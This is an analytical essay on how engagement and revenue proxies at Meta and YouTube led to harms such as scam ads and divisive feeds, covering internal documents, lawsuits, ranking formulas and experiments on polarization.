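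The strongest evidence that managers accepted the harm comes from Meta's business in China, where the government blocks Facebook but companies can still advertise to foreigners. Chinese advertisers brought in more than $18 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of it came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then asked the team to pause, "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

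In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had generated $28 million in banned ads in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from specially protected accounts controlled by large advertising agencies. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. He said Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. If so, the rise from 9% to 16% suggests the new approach worked less well in China than the old one.

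Accepting some fraud is not damning in itself, because eliminating it would mean banning many honest businesses too. But Meta's staff gave lost revenue as the reason for sparing accounts that they knew carried banned ads, so concern about wrongful bans can't fully explain this. Unless the documents Reuters quotes are badly unrepresentative, the best explanation for the enforcement rules is that Meta knew they allowed harm and accepted it. Nobody seems to have designed personalization to find victims, but Meta chose to leave that effect in place after staff had recorded it.

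### Checking who the advertisers are

Meta's staff believed that verifying every advertiser's identity would reduce scams. They estimated that introducing the checks would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking unverified advertisers. The company decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

Taiwan made advertiser verification a legal requirement in 2024. Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, and calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan. Meta complied. Regulators had earlier given Meta more time and been dissatisfied with the results, so this supports prediction 3, that putting the cost of harm into the objective works better than asking for restraint.

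In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% over about a year, but it had also started scanning ads with its own software and set up a site for reporting them.

When Meta blocked a scam ad in Taiwan, part of the harm moved abroad, because many scammers advertise in several countries at once and Meta's software showed the ad more often in the others. A document from March 2025 noted that this recovered some of the lost revenue and added, "This would go for harm as well". A regulator who looked only at Taiwan would have overestimated the benefit of blocking the ads.

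Japanese officials judged Meta by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads, for obvious scams. This measure was flawed because Meta could do well on it by removing only the ads those searches would find. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most often in the library, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within months, the staff went four days without finding any. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not require Meta to verify advertisers.

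Stone said this wasn't misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. But staff wrote that they wanted scam ads to be "not findable" by "regulators, investigators and journalists". This is close to prediction 4, that the number a regulator checks improves more than the underlying problem. Nobody has published a broader count for Japan that would show how large the difference is.

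Meta has since expanded advertiser verification. In March 2026 it said verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns*. The rest would come from low-risk businesses. On 19 November, a Meta policy director said 50% of its advertisers were verified (Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026)). Verified advertisers' share of revenue can exceed their share of all advertisers because a few large advertisers spend far more than many small ones.

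Revenue is a poor measure of this policy, however, because Meta could reach 90% by verifying large brands while leaving out many small accounts, which are cheap for scammers to create. It matters more whether Meta correctly identifies risky accounts. In Thailand, for instance, Meta began in late 2025 to require verification only from advertisers who "meet our risk criteria" (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). Even verified accounts are not always safe, since Propellerfish found that scammers use AI tools to forge documents.

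### Lawsuits and a possible European fine

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam ads in December 2025, citing the Reuters stories. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sued in April 2026 (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). Santa Clara County sued on 11 May on behalf of all Californians, under the state's laws on false advertising and unfair business practices (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026).

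On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads. It wants penalties for each violation, money back for consumers, a court-appointed monitor and the profits Meta made from the ads. Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, has similarly suggested that platforms should have to give up any money they earn from scam ads. In the auction example, Meta would then keep only its income from honest ads, which rises from nothing when scammers face no penalty in the auction to $11.25 when the penalty is 100%. Meta would therefore no longer gain from charging scammers slightly more and letting them keep advertising.

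Meta calls the Rhode Island suit "unfounded" (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). The day before the state filed it, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case. Meta's estimate of up to $1 billion in fines for scam ads may therefore have been too low, although the two cases involve different conduct.

Users who lost money are also suing Meta. Three sued in September over ads for cryptocurrency scams (MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026). In an older case, now before the Ninth Circuit, users argue that Meta broke its terms of service. Meta replies that the terms don't commit it to "the impossible task" of keeping every user from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

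On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), states that the risk from scam ads "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk reports. This assessment is hard to reconcile with the large fall in user reports that Meta describes. The Commission suggests verifying advertisers and making it easier to report large numbers of scam ads.

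Stone replied, "We flat out reject this." Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Based on 2024 revenue, that would be about $9.9 billion, more than Meta expected to earn in a year from its higher-risk scam ads.

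## Facebook's and Instagram's engagement ranking

Meta also ranks the posts that appear between its ads. In January 2018 the company, then called Facebook, changed the goal of its News Feed from finding posts that people would consider relevant to getting them to interact with friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said such interaction would be better for users than passively watching videos, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Within a year, staff were warning that the new ranking rewarded anger. Most of the public evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021.

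### Points for interaction

Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually leave. A team built a measure called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI, in little more than a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) lists the points MSI assigned to interactions in the first half of 2018.

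| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it contained at least about five different words. It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

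To choose the points, the team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments, in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to estimate how many more posts the recipients would write. The points therefore partly measured how well each kind of feedback kept people posting. A long insult earned as many points as a long message of sympathy, and Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the team doesn't seem to have asked about the content of posts or comments.

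The feed ranked posts by the interactions that the software predicted they would produce, including those further down a sharing chain, which staff called *downstream MSI*. The exact formula isn't public, but a simplified example shows how much downstream MSI could matter. Suppose a long comment is worth 30 points and Ana has a 2% chance of writing one on a post, which adds 0.6 points to the post's score. She also has a 1% chance of resharing the post, and a reshare would lead to ten long comments among people she may not know, worth 300 points. The possible reshare adds 3 points, five times as much as Ana's own possible comment.

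### A puppy and an argument

Consider a photo of a new puppy and a post that starts a political argument. The numbers of interactions are hypothetical.

| | Points each | Puppy photo | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 80 | 10 |
| Reactions | 5 | 10 "love" | 20 "angry" |
| Long comments | 30 | 4 | 30 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Total points | | 250 | 1,050 |

The photo gets 94 interactions and the argument 68, but the argument scores four times as high. If everyone commenting on the photo is a friend whose interactions count in full, and everyone in the argument is a stranger, the argument's score falls to 315, still higher than the photo's. Two people arguing for an hour can write many long comments, while most people who like a puppy photo only tap a button.

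### How publishers and parties adapted

The new ranking achieved much of what Facebook wanted commercially. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Accounts differ on how it affected time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report a decline, while Metz quotes a 2019 staff note describing an increase over 2018 in the time people spent looking at their feeds.

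The new ranking did less for the goal Zuckerberg had announced. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a comparison group without it. Another test that year found a 0.5% increase in the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction level. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

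In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while posts about animals and self-care struggled to get noticed. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining because it depended on Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's own researchers found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative. They found the same for 13 other popular publishers and sites.

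Political parties told Facebook of similar experiences. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that wants to attack its rivals has a reason to blame Facebook. Still, Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

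This resembles the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, in which people with other aims exploit a measure. Publishers and parties tried different posts, saw which spread, and made more of them, so much of the search for high-scoring strategies took place outside Facebook. The company's software did not write any of the angry posts. Lars Backstrom, then a Facebook vice president of engineering, said that any optimization "gets exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

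Facebook's original mistake is well described as a poor choice of proxy, because the company wanted friendly conversation but counted comments. Judging its response to the warnings of 2018 and 2019 requires looking at which fixes managers accepted and which they rejected.

### Lowering the value of anger

Facebook's "angry" button had been worth five likes since 2017. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged people to use it to show that they disliked something, although doing so would make Facebook show similar posts more often. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace what happened to its weight:

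- In 2018, Facebook cut all reactions from five points to four.
- In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and low-quality news. Staff proposed lowering the weight of some reactions, but managers cancelled a worldwide change at the last minute.
- In 2020, Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points. That September, it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

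After Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Users were as active as before. One likely reason activity didn't fall is that angry reactions were rare. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for "like". Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons, so most posts' scores hardly changed.

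The final change did not reduce activity, so lost engagement is a weak explanation for the delay. Some staff worried about treating emotions differently, and one pointed out that posts that cause anger can be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Public relations also played a part. In July 2020, staff asked the communications team whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

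If comments and reshares kept their old values, the new weights would not have put the puppy photo ahead of the argument among strangers. The photo's score would drop from 250 to 220 because "love" is worth less, and the argument's would drop from 315 to 285. The argument would keep its 65-point lead because nearly all its points come from long comments.

### Removing the sharing-chain term

Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In early tests, reducing the weight of downstream MSI for posts about politics and health lowered the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

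Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of posts. According to her memo about the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." He knew what the change was for but made its launch conditional on MSI, the measure that was causing the problem. Meta set a similar limit on its scam-ad team, but that limit was on lost revenue rather than lost interactions.

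Limiting the fix to politics and health also meant that software had to recognize those topics first. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* reported that the software often failed to do so in countries at risk of violence. Staff planned a month-long test in those countries that would remove the term from all posts and try two ways to slow long sharing chains. They preferred rules that ignored a post's content because these don't depend on fact-checkers or on software that understands the local language.

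In 2021 Facebook went further and stopped ranking political posts by how likely people were to comment on or share them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* reports that visits to Facebook fell by 0.18%, angry reactions fell by more than half, and bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also declined. The last three declines suggest a real improvement. The drop in angry reactions would be weak evidence on its own, because a post that fewer people see gets fewer reactions of every kind.

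A broader demotion of political content was less successful. Engagement with traditional outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60% while engagement with less trustworthy outlets rose, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. Zuckerberg ended the demotion by June 2022, but news continued to lose visibility. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) finds that reactions to posts from 40 news organizations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to non-news pages rose. It also finds that low-quality sources lost the most. Reactions to news rose again after Meta reversed its policy in 2025.

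### Posts that are "bad for the world"

Facebook could also leave the points alone and lower the scores of posts it considered harmful. This worked poorly for the most popular posts because scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that some scored as high as a billion. Facebook usually penalized a bad post by halving its score, which was too small a cut to keep a post with a score of a billion from reaching the top of any feed.

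In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. They were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that a team at the company then trained software to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and tested two ways of demoting them.

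| | Posts demoted | Strength | Objectionable posts | Times users opened Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | Fewer | Strong | Clearly reduced | Fell |
| Second test | More | Weaker | More remained than in the first test | No drop |

Facebook adopted the weaker version. The team wrote that the results of the first test "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning the number of times people opened Facebook. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changed the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. His reply does not rule out that time spent or sessions decided this case. A fall in sessions might also mean that people missed posts they valued, which would be a loss to users as well as to the company.

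Short tests can also mislead a company about its own interests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook removed, for one group of users, some of the ranking terms that favoured high-quality posts. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, which would have suggested that favouring quality was bad for business, but after two years they were less active than other users. The strong demotion might also have benefited the company eventually, but Facebook didn't keep it long enough to find out.

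Managers adopted several fixes, including some that slightly reduced use. But Facebook knew by 2019 at the latest that its ranking favoured harmful posts, and it repeatedly chose the remedy that protected engagement over the one that removed more of those posts. To that extent, the company had come to accept a harm that began as an unnoticed flaw in its use of engagement as a proxy.

### Does the feed change people's attitudes?

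Meta has argued that its ranking has little to do with political division. Its spokesman Andy Stone said in 2021, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He noted that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Showing people angrier posts could be harmful even if it didn't change their politics, but the larger accusation, that ranking deepens political division, depends on whether it does.

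The biggest tests took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. In separate experiments, they put posts in chronological order, removed reshares, and showed fewer posts from sources with the same political leaning as the user. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

The chronological feed experiment also supports another of Meta's arguments. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, said that without ranking, people would see "more, not less hate speech" and misinformation (Media Matters). According to Cunningham and colleagues, chronological order raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and cut time spent by 20% and 10% respectively. But the ordinary ranking combined predicted engagement with terms that favoured quality, and the experiment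 removed both, so it didn't test what would happen if Facebook kept the quality terms and gave less weight to comments.

The academics who led the project, Joshua Tucker and Talia Stroud, thought Meta read too much into the results. Stroud said Clegg's interpretation was "not the statement we would make" (Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*). Tucker pointed out that changing a feed for three months can't show what the world would be like without 10 or 15 years of social media (Reason). The tests also took place while Facebook was temporarily giving more weight to reliable news after the election, which may have made the ordinary feed calmer than usual.

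In an audit of Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied the narrower question of how people felt about the posts the algorithm chose for them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary, the algorithm picked political tweets that were more polarizing and lower in quality than those in a chronological feed. Users reported feeling angry or sad when they read the political tweets it recommended. These results don't conflict with the election studies, because a post can make someone angry for a minute without changing what they think of the other party a month later.

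In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues tested X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help, using a browser extension that moved polarizing posts down people's feeds as they loaded. After ten days, polarization in users' feelings towards the two parties had fallen by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. American polarization on this measure has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so the drop is as large as three or four years of that increase.

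*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, testing five rankings on 9,386 users over six months. One ranking moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down. Another added news from reliable outlets with a range of political views. Users felt warmer towards their own party than towards the other, and the five rankings narrowed that gap by an average of 1.5 points. The study found no effect on well-being, political knowledge or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

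| | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 election studies | Chronological order, no reshares, or fewer like-minded sources | Up to three months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Polarizing posts moved down | Ten days | 2.1 points lower |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings that favour constructive posts or news | Six months | 1.5 points lower |

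The results are less contradictory than they look, partly because the newer experiments targeted hostile or constructive posts directly, while chronological order removed hostile posts and quality filters together. The effects are also so small that a study can easily miss them. Stray and colleagues measured a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations on their full index, and Cunningham and colleagues had already concluded that ranking changes usually move broad attitudes by less than 0.05.

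The newer result is not very secure on its own, because Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes. If none of them had changed, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one appearing significant at the 5% level, assuming the outcomes were independent. But the effect was in the same direction for all five rankings, and the result agrees with the earlier one on X.

None of these experiments can measure the effect that publishers and parties described. If a Polish party makes its posts more negative in response to the ranking, people with the ordinary feed and people with the altered feed both live with nastier politics, so comparing the two groups misses that effect. The effect of engagement ranking could therefore be larger than any of these estimates, though nobody has measured how much larger. In Allcott (2019), leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections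 reduced polarization and improved well-being, but the experiment can't separate the effect of ranking from that of everything else on the site.

The experiment by Stray and colleagues also tested whether a less divisive feed costs the platform money. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so the effect on total use is uncertain. If the result for X holds up, its ranking was making people more hostile without keeping them on the site longer, so the ranking's target was a poor proxy for the owner's interests as well as users'.

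### The settlement over young users

Twenty-nine American states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended Meta's record on child safety.

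Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories on 26 August, less than ten days after the trial began. It will pay up to $17.1 billion. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The terms include a "hard cap" on the time young users can spend each day, restrictions on late-night use, a ban on push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta must also check users' ages more reliably and strengthen parental controls.

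These terms are mostly constraints, and none of the reported terms changes what the feed maximizes. A time cap limits how much of the feed a teenager sees, but the software can still put the posts with the highest predicted engagement first, so the cap mainly removes lower-ranked posts. A teenager who used to scroll for three hours and now stops after one sees fewer harmful posts in total, but those posts may make up a larger share of what they see. Content controls for material about self-harm and eating disorders address harmful posts more directly because they can keep a post out of the feed regardless of its predicted engagement.

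The cap can still be a reasonable remedy. If the main harm is lost sleep, a limit on late-night use addresses it without requiring anyone to measure well-being or agree on a better score. It works like the legal minimum for well-being in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed example.

The limits on "like" counts are harder to assess, and Meta's earlier tests of hiding them produced mixed results. Project Daisy, as staff called it, reduced revenue and engagement but made likes less important to teenagers and improved their well-being, according to the Shorenstein Center. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Instagram study in which hiding likes reduced negative comparisons with other people by only 2% and had no effect on general well-being. An opt-in setting would achieve almost nothing, because only 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to choose to do so. When Meta hid the counts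 by default and let users turn them back on, 35% left them hidden.

The payment is large but equals only about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. It was also far below what the states might have won. A lawyer for California told the court that penalties could be around $193 billion, and Meta's own lawyers had calculated a theoretical maximum of $1.4 trillion (Stanciuc (2026), in *The Meta social media trial*). James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the settlement "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". That prospect did persuade Meta to accept the limits. But the payment is for past conduct, and its size doesn't depend on how Meta ranks posts next year, so it gives the company a reason to change the score only if it expects to be sued again.

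Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some critics think the states obtained concessions that would have violated the First Amendment if a law or court had imposed them. Other states may therefore be unable to impose the same rules on companies that don't agree to them. This matters because a teenager who reaches the time limit on Instagram can open another app. Meta has called on YouTube and TikTok to set time limits for teenagers too (Holt, 2026, *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*). Meta has an obvious commercial interest in this, but the concern is also legitimate, since teenagers could spend much less time on Instagram without reducing their total time on social media.

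## YouTube's changes of ranking goal

YouTube has replaced the main goal of its recommendation system more than once, whereas Facebook mostly adjusted the weights within one score. Until 2012 YouTube favoured videos that people clicked on, then videos that kept them watching, and later videos they were likely to rate highly. In 2019 it also began demoting some videos however well they did on these measures. Google, which owns YouTube, has published a lot about how the ranking works, but outsiders can check few of the results it reports.

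### From clicks to watch time

In early 2011, YouTube's engineers set the recommendation software to maximize clicks, and views surged. Business Insider reports that Cristos Goodrow, who was responsible for search and recommendations, then found that people often hopped from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. In a 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The viewer clicks on a video that seems from its title and thumbnail to offer footage, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer tries another video, finds another fan talking, and keeps clicking. Clicks therefore rose partly because the recommendations were bad.

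In March 2012, YouTube began choosing suggested videos by how much viewing time they would lead to, and that October it extended the change to search. Views immediately fell by 20%, while the time people spent watching rose. YouTube was willing to lose a fifth of its views, which is good evidence that clicks had been a poor proxy for what it wanted. But it was not necessarily giving up profit, since it said in explaining the change that more watching also creates more opportunities for revenue. It also compared its audience's viewing with the several hours a day that households spent watching television.

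A few creators had already adapted by shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others by lengthening theirs to collect more minutes of viewing. YouTube told both groups that neither change would necessarily help, because it was trying to lengthen the whole viewing session.

Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, explain how the software predicted watch time. An ordinary click model learns the odds of a click, which are the number of times a video was shown and clicked divided by the number of times it was shown and ignored. Covington and Adams gave each click a weight equal to the time the person then spent watching, so the model learned

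odds = total watch time ÷ number of times people ignored the video

Suppose YouTube shows the misleading tennis video 1,000 times, and 100 people click and leave after a minute. The odds are 100 minutes watched ÷ 900 showings without a click, or 0.11. This is close to the true average of 0.10 minutes per showing because people ignore most of the videos they are shown. A video with only 40 clicks but 15 minutes of viewing per click gets 600 ÷ 960, or 0.63, and now ranks far above the misleading one. The formula counts only time spent on the recommended video, although the goal is a longer session.

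Watch time also had faults. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Fortune (2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company thought the measure rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. It adds that YouTube used such measures to decide how to pay its staff and build its software.

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and demoted them. Goodrow reports that this raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. If so, the software had not even been maximizing watch time over periods that long, probably because it ranked too highly the videos that kept people watching for one evening but made them less keen to return.

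### Asking viewers what they thought

By 2019, YouTube was looking for a better measure. The Star's *To answer critics, YouTube tries a new metric* (2019) describes two new measures. One was total time on the site, including comments. The other was "quality watch time", which the company had not yet fully defined. Goodrow's 2021 post describes a similar measure, *valued watch time*. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time people spend on videos they give four or five stars.

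The table applies each goal to four hypothetical videos, each shown 1,000 times to similar viewers.

| | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Rated 4 or 5 stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tennis video | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Random late-night clips | 40 | 15 | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| Language lesson | 30 | 10 | 300 | 80% | 240 |
| Flat-earth film | 10 | 40 | 400 | 90% | 360 |

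Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, and ranking by watch time puts the late-night clips first. Ranking by valued watch time works better than either, but it favours the flat-earth film because the few people who choose it love it.

Few viewers answer surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how everyone else would have answered. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind that Google researchers tested on a large, unnamed platform. About 2% of people responded to surveys there, and the platform had one answer for every few thousand records of behaviour such as clicks. In more than two million answers, people who had watched the same fraction of a video often gave it very different ratings, so surveys add information that watch time lacks.

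The predicted answers are still a proxy. The model predicts them from a person's viewing history and circumstances, so it can't distinguish two people who behave alike but feel differently. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) notes that most methods for predicting satisfaction rely on behaviour, strong causal assumptions or old data.

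The viewers who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Suppose YouTube surveys 10,000 viewers, half of them satisfied, and 3% of the satisfied viewers respond but only 1% of the others. YouTube would get 150 good ratings and 50 bad ones, and a model trained on them would estimate that 75% of viewers are satisfied. YouTube tests its model on answers it keeps out of the training data, but those come from the same kind of people, so the test would not reveal the error.

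Even perfectly accurate survey answers would measure only the viewer's satisfaction. A parent might give five stars to an anti-vaccination video, and that rating would not reflect the harm to a child who later catches measles.

### Combining the predictions

YouTube continued to use watch time alongside ratings. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. The system multiplies these predictions together, with weights that engineers set by hand.

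One way to weight predictions that are multiplied together is to raise each to a power. Suppose the software predicts 10 minutes of viewing and a 30% chance of a high survey rating for one video, and 6 minutes and 60% for another. If both powers are 1, the scores are 3.0 and 3.6, so the second video ranks higher. If engineers halve the power on the survey prediction, the scores become 5.5 and 4.6, and the first ranks higher. The fact that a formula includes surveys therefore reveals little about how much they affect the ranking.

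In a live test, a model that was better at learning several predictions at once raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%. A larger version of the old model, using the same amount of computation, raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%. This is evidence against a simple version of prediction 1, that stronger search finds more harmful strategies, because better predictions improved both measures. But neither measure includes harm to anyone except the viewer.

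Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) report in *Learned Ranking Function* that YouTube has since replaced this kind of fixed formula with a small model that learns how to combine the predictions. The model mainly maximizes people's satisfaction with what they watch, summed over future viewing, under constraints that stop secondary objectives from falling too low. It counts only the satisfaction that a suggested video adds. A person who ignores the suggestions beside a video might find something better on the homepage, so the model subtracts the satisfaction predicted in that case.

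When the engineers removed that subtraction in a test, satisfaction from the suggestions beside the video rose by 0.2%, but YouTube's overall measure fell by 0.46%. A team that measured only its own page would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

### Demoting "borderline" videos

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included phony miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still search for them or subscribe to the channels that made them.

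To find borderline videos, YouTube relies on evaluators around the world, who follow public guidelines to judge whether a video is misleading, intolerant or harmful, among other things. Each video they assess gets up to nine opinions, and doctors help with medical claims. YouTube trains models on the evaluators' consensus and uses these models to score all other videos. If the models classify a video as borderline, the system demotes it, even if viewers would click on it, finish it and give it five stars.

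Like the satisfaction survey, this method uses a model to extend a few people's judgments to everything on the site. But the evaluators judge whether a video might do harm, which viewers' ratings don't measure. The flat-earth film in the table would lose first place to the language lesson.

YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reports a 70% average drop in US watch time of borderline videos recommended from channels that the viewer doesn't subscribe to. The drop is measured from January 2019, when the company started demoting these videos, to four weeks in September and October, and covers more than 30 separate changes.

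The 70% drop applies only to viewing that came through such recommendations, so total viewing of borderline content may have fallen by less. If people watched 100 hours of it before the change, 40 of them through these recommendations, a 70% cut would reduce those 40 hours to 12 and the total to 72, if nothing else changed. The total would fall less if some viewers then subscribed or searched for the same videos. YouTube did not give total hours, and said only that borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of US viewing, less than meditation videos.

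By March 2021, YouTube had extended the demotion to every country where it operates. It aims to keep the views that borderline videos get from these recommendations below 0.5% of all views.

Goodrow argues that the old ranking did not serve YouTube's interests either. He says that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average, that most viewers don't want them, and that many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. If he is right, the ranking goal was a poor proxy for YouTube's own interests, and YouTube did not profit from the harm. But average engagement is not the best test, because a personalized system can recommend such videos to the minority who watch them for hours. YouTube also has an interest in saying that responsibility is good for business, and it has not published the cost or benefit of the 2019 change.

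### What viewers choose and what YouTube suggests

Outside researchers have mostly studied political videos. Some record what real people watch, while others use *sock puppets*, automated browsers that imitate viewers, to record what YouTube recommends. Earlier sock puppet studies found ideologically biased recommendations, but studies of real viewers found that their consumption of radical videos did not increase over time on average and matched their habits elsewhere online.

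Neither method can isolate the effect of the recommendations. Viewing records leave out the suggestions people ignored, and a puppet that follows every suggestion doesn't show what a person would have watched without them.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) combined bots with the viewing histories of 125 Americans, 93 who watched substantial amounts of far-right material and 32 who watched mostly centrist videos. For each person, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three each followed a fixed rule for choosing recommended videos, taking the top one in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

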